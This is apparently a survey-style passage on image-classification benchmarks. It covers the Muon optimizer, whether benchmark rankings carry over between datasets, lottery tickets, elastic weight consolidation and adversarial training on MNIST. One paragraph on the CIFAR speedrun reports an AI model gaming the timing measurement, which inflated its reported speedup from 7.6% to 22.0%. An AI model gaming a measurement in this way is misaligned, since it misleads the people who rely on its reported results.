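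Calculating the directions explicitly would be too slow. Muon instead applies a formula to the whole matrix that has the same effect as applying a simple function to each strength repeatedly. The basic version of the function is 2*x* − 1.5*x*³ + 0.5*x*⁵, after scaling so that no strength exceeds 1. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.199, then 0.385, 0.689, 0.965 and 1.000. A strength of 0.9 reaches 1.00 after one round and stays there. Muon uses other coefficients, which raise weak strengths faster but leave the strengths only approximately equal. In Jordan's experiments, this loss of precision did no harm.

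The path from there to large language models has several steps, and the evidence for them differs:

1. **A small language model.** In October 2024 Muon set a record in a similar contest to train a small model of the GPT-2 type, improving the speed by a factor of 1.35. The next twelve records, by seven different people, all kept it. Each Muon step takes longer than a step of AdamW, the standard optimizer, so anyone who could tune AdamW to learn as much per step could have taken the record by switching back.
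2. **A model with 1.5 billion weights.** With Muon, eight graphics processors took 10 hours to reach the level of GPT-2's largest version on a language test. With AdamW they took 13.3 hours.
3. **Commercial models.** At the end of 2024 nobody knew whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion weights. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used it to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion, and another Chinese laboratory used it for GLM-4.5. PyPI's *Muon optimizer*, the page from which programmers download the software, lists both the CIFAR-10 record and Moonshot's work among its results.
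4. **Standard tools and independent comparisons.** NVIDIA has described how to divide the work between many processors, which is harder for Muon because it needs the changes for a whole layer at once. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) cites two careful comparisons, from 2025 and 2026, that place Muon among the strongest optimizers for training language models. Its own two modified versions did better still on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights.

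Results on text, rather than the method's record on CIFAR-10, persuaded language-model developers to use it in large models. Moonshot's engineers also found that some weights grew too large in long training runs, a problem the short contests had not revealed. They had to add weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, although ordinary weight decay had done more harm than good in the small language-model contest.

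The company Hiverge brought the CIFAR speed record down to 1.98 seconds, and in 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 improved Hiverge's program to 1.83 seconds. According to Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable trained the network first on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then on 28 by 28, and used the full size only for the rest of the run. The technique came from speed contests on ImageNet, a larger dataset, where it was already common.

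Fable also found ways to reduce its measured training time without training any faster. It moved preparation outside the timed part, let the processor cool down for 60 seconds before each run and resubmitted its program to try to get a faster machine. Measured training time fell by 22.0%, but the real improvement was 7.6% after Fulcrum removed these tricks.

### Whether accuracy scores narrowed the field

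Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks helped make AI research a monoculture, a field that puts most of its effort into ever-larger deep networks and neglects other approaches. Before 2012, they write, researchers valued accuracy most but also cared about other qualities. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it, and theorists favoured simple models. Several families of method were about equally accurate, as on MNIST, and each was popular for a time.

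After AlexNet, accuracy kept rising as networks grew. The safest way for a researcher to get the record score needed to publish was to start from the best existing network and change it slightly. Large technology companies, which had the most data and computers, had little reason to try anything riskier. In Koch and Peterson's estimates of publication rates up to 2018, work on deep learning rose sharply from 2013 while work on other methods stayed level, which they count as a decline because the field was growing so fast. They also note that deep networks are harder to explain, use more electricity and need more data than the methods they displaced.

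*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later account of the same history, describes a symbiosis in which benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and the networks were so hard to understand that reviewers had little besides the scores to judge them by. The complaint is still current. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, argues that researchers should begin with an idea about how networks learn, work out what pattern it predicts in a real model, and design an experiment to look for it. Small experiments would then count even if they set no record.

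After Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy in a prize speech, LeCun gave the best-known reply in 2017. He said that preferring methods because theory can explain them, when others work better, is like searching for lost keys under a street light because that is where the light is. Koch and Peterson, who report the exchange, do not dispute that the methods worked. They say nobody can settle whether a monoculture is better or worse for knowledge, but they credit this one with moving AI closer to its original goal of general intelligence.

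MNIST counts against the simplest version of Koch and Peterson's thesis, that ranking methods by accuracy was enough to narrow the field. Researchers ranked methods on MNIST by accuracy for well over a decade while support vector machines, neural networks and other approaches competed. The field narrowed only when large datasets and fast processors gave deep learning a clear lead. Koch and Peterson mostly agree, saying that deep learning won because it benefited most from data and computing. Accuracy scores then made that lead visible but did not measure the qualities in which other methods were stronger.

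It is harder to know whether the alternatives would have caught up with the same effort. Schmidt describes two serious attempts to improve them. Two of his colleagues worked for several years on kernel methods, the family that includes support vector machines, and reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the level of AlexNet in 2012. Their method borrowed its structure from convolutional networks, needed about 100 times as much computing, and had no published result on ImageNet. Other researchers spent years on wavelets, a signal-processing technique for describing images, and by 2020 had beaten AlexNet on ImageNet by six percentage points, while neural networks had beaten it by 32. Both attempts suggest that deep networks had a real advantage, but they involved only a handful of people, while thousands were improving neural networks.

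## Whether a better score on one dataset means a better model on another

People variously take a higher benchmark score to mean that a model will be about as accurate on other images, that it will still beat its rivals on them, or that it will be useful for a practical job. A model's accuracy rarely stays the same on other images, though the ranking of models often does, with important exceptions. Usefulness depends on many things the score doesn't measure.

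Models scored lower on the new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and their ranking barely changed. However, those test sets were meant to match the original images, and datasets that other people collected for other purposes differ from the originals much more.

### Training on one collection and testing on another

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, used six photograph collections that all contained labelled cars, including ImageNet and PASCAL VOC, which was the basis of a yearly object-recognition contest. For each collection, they trained a program on 500 pictures with a car and 2,000 without. They then tested each program on all six collections, using 50 pictures with a car and 1,000 without from each, and averaged the results of 20 runs. The program ranked the pictures by how likely each was to contain a car. Its score, called average precision, is 100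 if every car picture ranks above all the others and about 5 if the order is random.

| Trained on | Score on the same collection | Average score on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 |

When programs were tested on a different image collection from the one they were trained on, their average score fell by about half. The program trained on Caltech-101 was nearly perfect on its own collection, but it did worse on other collections than the program trained on PASCAL VOC, which had seemed mediocre on its own collection.

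Some of these differences come from how hard each test is. When Torralba and Efros repeated the experiment with people instead of cars, the program trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on the other datasets, mainly because two of them were easy.

The collections also contain different kinds of picture. Caltech-101 mostly has cars seen from the side, while ImageNet tends towards racing cars. Given only cars cropped from their photographs, a program could tell which of five collections they came from 61% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Torralba and Efros add that photographers tend to take similar views of an object, that labellers define the same category differently, and that the collections use different examples of things that are not cars.

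Earlier image-recognition programs used hand-designed measurements and little training data, but deep networks can still do worse on a dataset other than the one they were trained on. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) rebuilt ImageNet from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures, choosing each picture by its caption alone. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the rebuilt version. Pictures within a class resemble each other much more in ImageNet, which Shirali and Hardt attribute to how the pictures were chosen. ImageNet's workers saw each picture before accepting it, which favoured typical-looking examples, whereas a caption gives only limited information about how a picture looks.

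### Evidence that the order carries over

A researcher choosing between two designs can accept a fall in accuracy if the better design stays ahead. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 convolutional networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other datasets. These included CIFAR-10 and collections of food, birds, cars and textures. The researchers used each network in three ways:

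1. They kept the network's ImageNet weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its internal representation of each new picture.
2. They started from the ImageNet weights and continued training the whole network on the new pictures, which is called fine-tuning.
3. They kept only the design and trained the network on the new pictures from scratch.

To compare gains on easy and hard datasets, they converted each accuracy *p* to log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On this scale, going from 98% to 99% is about as large a gain as going from 50% to 67%, since both roughly double the odds of a right answer. They then averaged each network's results over the 12 datasets and calculated the correlation with its ImageNet accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

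The correlation was 0.99 with fixed weights and 0.96 with fine-tuning, but only 0.55 for networks trained from scratch. Among the networks trained from scratch, it was 0.86 on the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images and 0.29 on the seven smaller ones, and the 0.29 could be due to chance.

The figure of 0.99 also depended on training all 16 networks on ImageNet in the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues used the versions that other researchers had published, the correlation for fixed weights was low and not significant. Some of those researchers had used training techniques that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point but made the network's internal representation much less useful for other pictures. The resulting loss was about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. A training method can therefore slightly improve a network's ImageNet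 score while making it much worse on other datasets.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, ran a harder test of whether models keep the same ranking on a different dataset, using captioned web images collected to match ImageNet only in size and number of classes. They started from nouns in WordNet, removed every class that appears in ImageNet, and used a language model to find pictures whose captions fitted the dictionary definitions of the rest. A network could tell ImageNot's pictures from ImageNet's with 97% accuracy.

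The researchers trained nine well-known designs on ImageNot from scratch, including AlexNet, vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network. Because they knew which ranking to expect, they gave every design the same amount of tuning, fixed in advance, so that they could not keep adjusting one until it reached its expected rank.

"ImageNot: A contrast with ImageNet preserves model rankings" compares nine network designs on ImageNet and on ImageNot, a dataset of similar size with different classes. The designs ranked in the same order on both, although accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot and from 57% to 85% on ImageNet. The best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and across all nine designs, accuracy relative to AlexNet had a correlation of 0.99 between the two.

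Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a benchmark like ImageNot could have led researchers to the same improvements. Their experiment supports only part of this, because all nine designs had already succeeded on ImageNet. It cannot reveal a design that researchers dropped for doing badly on ImageNet but that would have done well on ImageNot.

### Evidence that it does not

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, drew 500 convolutional networks at random from one broad family, with varying depth and width in each stage but nearly equal total computation. They trained every network from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets, then measured the rank correlation between the networks' order on ImageNet and their order on each of the other datasets. A rank correlation is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and 0 for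 no relationship.

| Dataset | Classes | Rank correlation with ImageNet | Rank correlation with ImageNet cut to a similar number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
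| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

The zero for concrete means little, since almost every network was nearly perfect on it. The negative figures for power lines and natural scenes are more serious, because choosing a network by its ImageNet score would have given worse results there than choosing at random. Shallow networks did best on both datasets, while the best ImageNet networks were all fairly deep. The deeper networks also made more mistakes on the training pictures of these two datasets, so they had not simply memorised those pictures.

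Tuggener and colleagues suspected that networks ranked differently on different datasets partly because the number of classes differed. They deleted randomly chosen classes from ImageNet until 100, 10, 5 or 2 remained, and retrained all 500 networks each time. The networks ranked almost the same with 100 classes as with 1,000, but with two classes the ranking had almost no relationship to the original. Comparing each dataset with the version of ImageNet closest in number of classes raised the average correlation from 0.19 to 0.51. Keeping all 1,000 classes but only ten pictures of each helped much less.

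The obvious objection to the study is that the training was short and basic. The networks' error rates on CIFAR-10 were between about 18% and 40%, while standard networks reach 5% or 6%. Tuggener and colleagues therefore trained all 500 networks on CIFAR-10 for more than six times as long. The best error rate fell below 10%, and the relationship with ImageNet performance stayed much the same.

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) used six datasets of images collected for practical purposes, covering animals photographed by automatic cameras, eye disease, proteins under a microscope, skin cancer, diseased cassava leaves and land use seen from satellites. They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and tuned the settings of each one extensively.

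Across all 19 networks, a better ImageNet score seemed to go with better results on the practical datasets. Among the networks above 70% on ImageNet, the relationship nearly disappeared, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.44. Ten more points on ImageNet went with an improvement of half a point or less on four of the six datasets, about one point on the animal pictures, and three on the proteins.

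When networks with better ImageNet scores do no better on another dataset, the reason may only be that the dataset has become too easy. Fang and colleagues give the example of MNIST, where a network with a mediocre ImageNet score already gets 99% of the digits right, so a better one has almost no room to improve. Most networks also exceeded 99% on the satellite pictures.

Scores on the eye-disease pictures had plenty of room to improve, but the gains came from changes to the data and training. The scores measure agreement with clinicians' grades, with 1 as perfect agreement, and the best entry in a public contest had reached 0.936. Altering the colours and geometry of the training pictures more strongly added about 0.03 by itself. With larger images and extra training data as well, ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890, although ResNet-152 is the better network on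 ImageNet.

### Reconciling the results

| Study | Networks | Other datasets | Training | Agreement with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kornblith and colleagues | 16 known designs | 12, all from the web | Fixed weights, fine-tuned, from scratch | 0.99, 0.96, 0.55 |
| Salaudeen and Hardt | 9 landmark designs | ImageNot | From scratch | Same order |
| Tuggener and colleagues | 500 random designs with equal computation | 8, from many fields | From scratch | −0.44 to 0.97 |
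| Fang and colleagues | 19 known designs | 6 practical ones | Fine-tuned | 0.05 to 0.44 above 70% on ImageNet |

The choice of networks explains some of the disagreement. Two of the groups trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. Salaudeen and Hardt's nine designs kept their ImageNet order on average, though many of the best ones were too close to separate. For Tuggener and colleagues' 500 designs, the correlation between results on the two datasets was −0.10. The nine designs differ greatly in size and come from a decade of research, while the 500 differ only in how they arrange the same amount of computation. Large improvements seem to carry over better than small differences. Zoph and colleagues also enlarged the network they had found on CIFAR-10 when they successfully moved it to ImageNet.

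However, Kornblith and colleagues' networks were within about nine points of each other on ImageNet, and their ImageNet accuracy still had a correlation of 0.96 with their average performance on 12 other datasets. Averaging probably helped, because a network's unusually good and bad results partly cancel out, while the other studies report each dataset separately.

Networks that start from ImageNet weights keep what they learned from its images, and better networks usually learned more. This probably explains most of the difference between 0.96 with fine-tuning and 0.55 from scratch. Tuggener and colleagues found that the order of networks moved closer to ImageNet's on datasets where starting from ImageNet weights reduced errors most. But Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks and found little agreement, so starting from ImageNet weights does not guarantee a similar order.

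Fang and colleagues blame the source of the pictures. They traced all 12 of the datasets in the 2018 study to the web, where ImageNet's pictures also came from, and found that their own six were further from ImageNet on a statistical measure of image similarity. When they ran their procedure on CIFAR-10, they found the strong correlation again. Since CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, they take this as evidence that the number of classes is not the cause. Tuggener and colleagues' evidence for the number of classes came from networks trained from scratch, so both groups may be right about their own setting.

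The source of the pictures is not a complete explanation either. The insect pictures, taken of specimens in a natural history museum, had the highest correlation of all, and the protein pictures, which look nothing like ImageNet's, gained the most from better ImageNet networks. ImageNot consists of web pictures in 1,000 classes, so it matches ImageNet in the two respects that these studies suggest matter most.

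### Choosing datasets that preserve the order

If no single dataset ranks models correctly everywhere, a small, varied group might do better. Fang and colleagues tested whether a network's average result on five of their six datasets helped predict its result on the sixth, beyond what its ImageNet accuracy already predicted. It did for every dataset except the satellite pictures. They suggest using the average over all six as an additional benchmark.

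Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, studied how to choose such a group of datasets without first running every model on every dataset. They describe each dataset by numbers that represent features such as its size and typical patterns in its data. One simple method starts with the dataset least like the average and repeatedly adds the one least like any already chosen.

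In tests on 112 datasets of measurements over time, the best method for choosing a subset picked five datasets on which the models ranked almost as they did on the full collection, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Careful choice also beat random choice on 57 language tasks, but it was hardly better than random on 30 product-recommendation datasets. None of these collections contains images, so how well careful choice works for image benchmarks is unknown.

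A fixed ranking of models also can't reflect differences between tasks, however well someone chooses the datasets. *LOVM* (2023), a study of how to choose among models that link pictures with text, points out that ranking models by ImageNet accuracy gives the same order for every task. The true order changed from task to task, and methods that used a text description of the task could predict some of the change.

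### What a score can support

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite dataset can measure a general ability such as "visual understanding". They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the world, with a carrot room, a tall hall and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They consider ImageNet's classes about as arbitrary, because they include many breeds of dog alongside broad categories. In a 2011 version, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. They also say that more pictures would not help, because any collection reflects somebody's choices.

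They accept benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks, but object when people treat a few datasets as measures of general ability and use the scores to advertise products. For broader questions, they recommend methods such as analysing a system's errors, testing it separately on different groups of people, and removing its parts one at a time to learn what each contributes.

Researchers have made bolder claims about what benchmarks measure since MNIST. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) notes that the makers of MNIST and ImageNet presented them as datasets for assessing accuracy, while researchers now describe some language-model benchmarks as measures of general intelligence.

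Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a way to check such claims, which they adapt from the theory of psychological tests. They treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument whose scores support a conclusion only together with further assumptions. The broader the conclusion, the more assumptions it needs:

| Conclusion | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| The model will do as well on new data of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, a random sample and numerous enough |
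| It will do as well on other datasets | Results stay stable when the data, the exact problem or the score changes |
| It is good at the task in general | The benchmark captures the task, its data represent the classes, and its score reflects success |
| Nobody could predict much better | Researchers tried varied models with enough data and recorded the relevant facts |
| People should use it for a certain purpose | The decision reflects real costs and benefits, treats groups fairly and does no wider harm |

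Freiesleben and Zezulka find that ImageNet scores only partly justify claims about a model's general ability. One weak point is the competition's five-guess rule, which counts an answer as correct if any of the five guesses matches the label. A program that labels a picture of a miniature schnauzer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" is marked correct. One that suggests two other kinds of schnauzer, a mailbox, a street sign and an Irish terrier is marked wrong, although all five are reasonable guesses for a dog sitting in a street. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about how models rank much better than claims about their accuracy.

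This is also Hardt's answer to the critics. He calls model rankings, rather than scores, the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. On this view, ImageNet never had to represent the visual world, because researchers needed it only to find out which designs were better. That answers much of Raji and colleagues' criticism of arbitrary classes. But a ranking doesn't help someone who needs to know how often a system will fail, and the results for power lines and eye disease show that rankings can also change from one dataset to another.

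Suppose a paper reports that a new network makes 30 mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 test digits and an older one makes 45, and concludes that the new network reads handwriting better. If the new network corrects 25 of the older one's mistakes and adds 10 of its own, it leads by 2.5 standard deviations on Yadav and Bottou's paired test. That is good evidence that it reads digits by MNIST's two groups of writers more accurately. Its true error rate is probably above 0.30%, since every model Yadav and Bottou tested did worse on the rebuilt digits.

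A network needs a separate test on digits from other writers, as the gap between census employees and students in NIST's data showed. A new group of writers could also reverse the order of two networks with similar scores. Saying that a network is better at "reading handwriting" is a broader claim, because handwriting includes letters and words, and reading it involves finding where one character ends and the next begins, whereas MNIST's digits are already separated and centred.

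To decide whether to install the network, a post office would have to know how many whole ZIP codes it misreads and which places they belong to, since error rates differed widely between places in Wagstaff's test. The network with 30 mistakes could be the worse choice if most of those mistakes involve digits common in the post office's area.

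## Findings from small images that held up and findings that did not

Researchers also use small images to study how neural networks learn. The ranking of network designs often carries over to other images, but a finding about learning can depend on a feature of the digits that nobody noticed at the time. Later work has shown what four findings from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST depended on.

### Subnetworks that learn on their own

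Engineers can often delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without making it less accurate, a step known as pruning. A pruned network is cheaper to run. It would also be cheaper to train, but a network with few connections usually learns slowly and ends up less accurate if it starts from random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found small networks that do train well, using this procedure:

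1. Give a network random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the 20% of its weights that are closest to zero.
4. Set the remaining weights back to their starting values and return to step 2.

On MNIST, "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" used a multilayer perceptron with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and 266,000 weights. Each round of pruning removes 20% of the remaining weights, so about 3.5% are left after 15 rounds.

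The pruned networks were often better than the full one. With 21% of the weights, a network reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner. With 13.5%, it was more than 0.3 percentage points more accurate. Performance fell back to the full network's level only at 3.6% of the weights, which is fewer than 10,000. Frankle and Carbin called these subnetworks winning tickets, because they seemed to have drawn lucky starting weights. When they kept the connections of the 21% network but gave it new random weights, it took 2.5 times as long to train and was half a percentage point less accurate.

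Small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern more strongly. The best pruned versions learned up to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks and were more than three points more accurate. In networks with about 20 layers, pruned versions trained at the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, did no better than the same connections with new random weights. To make them do better, Frankle and Carbin had to lower the rate or raise it gradually at the start of training. They did not try ImageNet, because the search requires training a network 15 or more times.

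*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) reports that a pruning method that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet. The method removes some of a trained network's weights and resets the rest to their starting values. On MNIST, a perceptron pruned this way classified 98.2% of images correctly, compared with 98.3% for the full network and 96.7% for a network pruned at random. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 pruned this way classified 73.7% correctly, compared with 76.1% for the full network and 73.1% for a network pruned at random.

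The remedy was to reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of their starting values. For ResNet-50, resetting to the values after five passes through the data, or 5.5% of the training, was enough for the pruned network to match the full one.

Frankle and colleagues explained the difference by testing how much chance matters during training. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, showing each copy the images in a different random order, and then mixed the two sets of final weights in various proportions, such as half and half. If every mixture is about as accurate as the two copies, the random order made no important difference to where training ended.

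"Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" (2020) trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, with the data in different random orders, and then measured the error of mixtures of their final weights. For a perceptron on MNIST, the mixtures' error rate was less than a percentage point higher than that of the trained copies. For every larger network tested, the mixtures did no better than guessing unless the copies shared the first part of their training, about 3% of it for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Heavily pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when mixtures of their copies also kept the error low.

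On MNIST, the starting weights largely determine the outcome, while larger networks on harder images need some training first. MNIST's easy images are probably part of the reason, but these experiments changed the network as well as the images. Training settings also matter. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 at a tenth of the usual learning rate could be pruned and reset to its starting weights, although the lower rate reduced the full network's accuracy by about three points.

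Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, added to the evidence for this explanation. With a training method chosen for its stability, they could reset large networks to their starting weights. They also found that winning tickets tend to return to the same region of weights that the full network had reached. The tickets therefore could not have been found without first training the full network, which undermines the original hope of reducing the computation needed for training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, still list efficiency and scalability as open problems, and complain that researchers have not agreed on a standard experimental setting.

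### Learning one task after another

A neural network that learns a second task usually forgets the first, because training overwrites the weights that the first task needed. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), a DeepMind paper, proposed elastic weight consolidation, a remedy that makes the weights that matter most for the old task harder to change.

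After the network has learned task A, the method records each weight's value, θ*ᵢ, and estimates its importance, *F*ᵢ. The importance is the average squared gradient: how sharply the network's log probability for a label changes when that weight changes. While the network learns task B, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where L_B is the ordinary loss on task B and λ sets how much the old task counts. Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important weight.

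Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on a series of tasks made from MNIST. Each task applied its own random rearrangement of the 784 pixels to every image. A multilayer perceptron does not use the spatial arrangement of pixels, so each task is as hard for it as ordinary MNIST but needs different weights. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. With a penalty that held all the weights equally close to their earlier values, it remembered those tasks better but could not learn the new ones well. With elastic weight consolidation, it remembered the earlier tasks and learned the new ones. The method also let one network learn several Atari games in sequence, though with lower scores than separate networks reached.

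Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, argued that the shuffled digits made the problem unrealistically easy. They set out five requirements for a fair test:

- Images from new tasks should sometimes look like images from old ones.
- All the tasks should share the same output units.
- Nobody should tell the network during testing which task an image comes from.
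- The network should not go back and train on old tasks.
- There should be more than two tasks.

Shuffled MNIST breaks the first requirement because a shuffled image looks like noise to a network trained on another arrangement of the pixels. Farquhar and Gal compare it to a Mars rover whose sensors have been randomly rewired, whereas a real rover would meet new terrain that looks misleadingly like terrain it has already seen.

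They measured the effect using the entropy of the network's predictions, which is near zero when the network puts almost all its probability on one answer and grows as the probability spreads over several. Early in training on a second task, the average entropy was 0.453 for shuffled digits. It was 0.003 when the first task was the digits 0 to 4 and the second was 5 to 9, so the network classified each new digit as one of the old ones with almost complete confidence.

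Confident mistakes cause large changes to the weights. For each output unit, the error signal is the predicted probability minus the correct value, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. A network that is sure a 7 is a 1 therefore gets nearly the largest possible signal at the units for both digits. The penalty for moving the weights offers no resistance at first, because the weights have not yet moved. This explains only part of the failure. Farquhar and Gal made the penalty in a related method up to 1,000 times stronger, and the method did not improve significantly.

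The simplest test that meets all five requirements also uses MNIST. The network learns 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9, and finally has to say which of the ten digits an image shows. van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, ran this test and easier versions of it, and also compared elastic weight consolidation with replay. Replay trains a second network to generate imitations of the old images and mixes them into the new training data. These are the average accuracies over all the tasks:

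| Test | Ordinary training | Elastic weight consolidation | Replay with generated images | All tasks learned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of digits, told which pair | 87.2% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Pairs of digits, say whether it is the first or second of its pair | 59.2% | 64.0% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Pairs of digits, name the digit | 19.9% | 20.0% | 91.8% | 97.9% |
| Shuffled pixels, name the digit | 78.5% | 94.3% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
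| Shuffled pixels, name the digit and the arrangement | 17.3% | 25.0% | 96.4% | 97.6% |

A network that knew only the last pair of digits would score 20% in the third row, so elastic weight consolidation preserved nothing useful there. It had looked successful in the shuffled-pixel test because that test did not require the network to tell old classes from new ones. Replay did well throughout, but van de Ven and Tolias warn that MNIST digits are easy to generate and that replay may not work as well with more complicated images.

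When Farquhar and Gal repeated their experiments on the harder Fashion-MNIST, the easy versions of the test still failed to separate the methods clearly. A better-designed test showed the weakness even on MNIST digits.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* under the same title and confirmed that elastic weight consolidation reduces forgetting on shuffled and on rotated digits. The original result therefore holds for tests of that kind. The classes stay the same from task to task in both tests, so the replication does not address Farquhar and Gal's criticism.

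Elastic weight consolidation has failed on larger images much as it did on MNIST digits learned in pairs. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) used it to train a ResNet-18 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in five groups of 20. The network's final accuracy was 17.8%. Remembering only the last group, perfectly, would give 20%. With 20 groups of five, its final accuracy was 5.5%.

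Liu and Chang trace much of the failure to the importance estimates. If a network gives the right class a probability of 0.99, the error signal at that output is 0.01, and the importance estimate uses its square, 0.0001. So the better the network has learned a class, the less important the weights for that class seem, and the smaller the penalty for changing them. Liu and Chang reverse the signs of the output scores while calculating importance, so that a confident right answer produces a large signal. This raised the accuracy after five groups from 17.8% to 46.9%, but the network still forgot a lot.

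Van de Ven and Tolias had already encountered the problem on MNIST. They had to make the penalty several orders of magnitude stronger than other researchers had, and suspected this was because two digits are so easy to tell apart that the gradients are tiny after training.

### Digits that a threshold can protect

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a network misclassifies it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks to resist such changes. They let an attacker change every pixel by up to a fixed amount and looked for the weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst allowed change δ:

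min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an image and y its label. Finding the worst change exactly is too hard, so they approximated it. Their attack starts from a random allowed change, repeatedly alters the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and after each step brings any pixel that has gone too far back within the limit. They then trained the network on the altered images.

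Under the strongest attacks tested, the best MNIST network still read more than 89% of the digits correctly, while the CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of its photographs correctly. The MNIST network did better even though the attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white, compared with only about 3% for each CIFAR-10 colour value.

The explanation lies in the first layer of the MNIST network, which used only three of its 32 filters after training. Each of the three acted as a threshold on single pixels, passing on a value only if the pixel was bright enough. This defends well when images are nearly black and white. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can raise a blank pixel to 0.3 or lower a fully inked one to 0.7, and a threshold at 0.5 still separates them. The attacker can push a pixel across that threshold only if it started between 0.2 and 0.8. On MNIST,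 such pixels lie mostly along the edges of strokes, which became grey when the original program smoothed NIST's black-and-white scans.

CIFAR-10 has no similar shortcut, because many pixel values in a colour photograph lie in the middle of the range and a threshold would destroy information that the network needs.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Lukas Schott and colleagues found that Mądry's network did not do much better than turning every pixel black or white before classifying the image. It was also highly vulnerable to other kinds of attack, such as changing a few pixels by a large amount, which turning pixels black or white does not stop. They concluded that MNIST was "far from being solved" in terms of robustness to attack, at a time when many researchers thought it too easy to be worth studying. Their own network resisted several kinds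 of attack, and most of the changes needed to fool it also made the digit look more like another digit to people.

Thresholds can also make a network look safer than it is. Attacks that follow gradients rely on how small changes to pixels affect the loss. Below a threshold, a small change makes no difference, so the attack gets no direction even if a larger change would succeed. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) examined networks trained against several kinds of attack at once and found that those with thresholding filters were often vulnerable to attacks that use only the network's final answers. But the number of such filters did not consistently predict how well a network would withstand attacks, so counting them cannot replace testing with different attacks.

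Mądry's training method held up better than its MNIST score. A network trained this way classifies 46% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, which is far from secure, but ordinary networks get almost none right under the same attack.

### Digits that seem more probable than clothes

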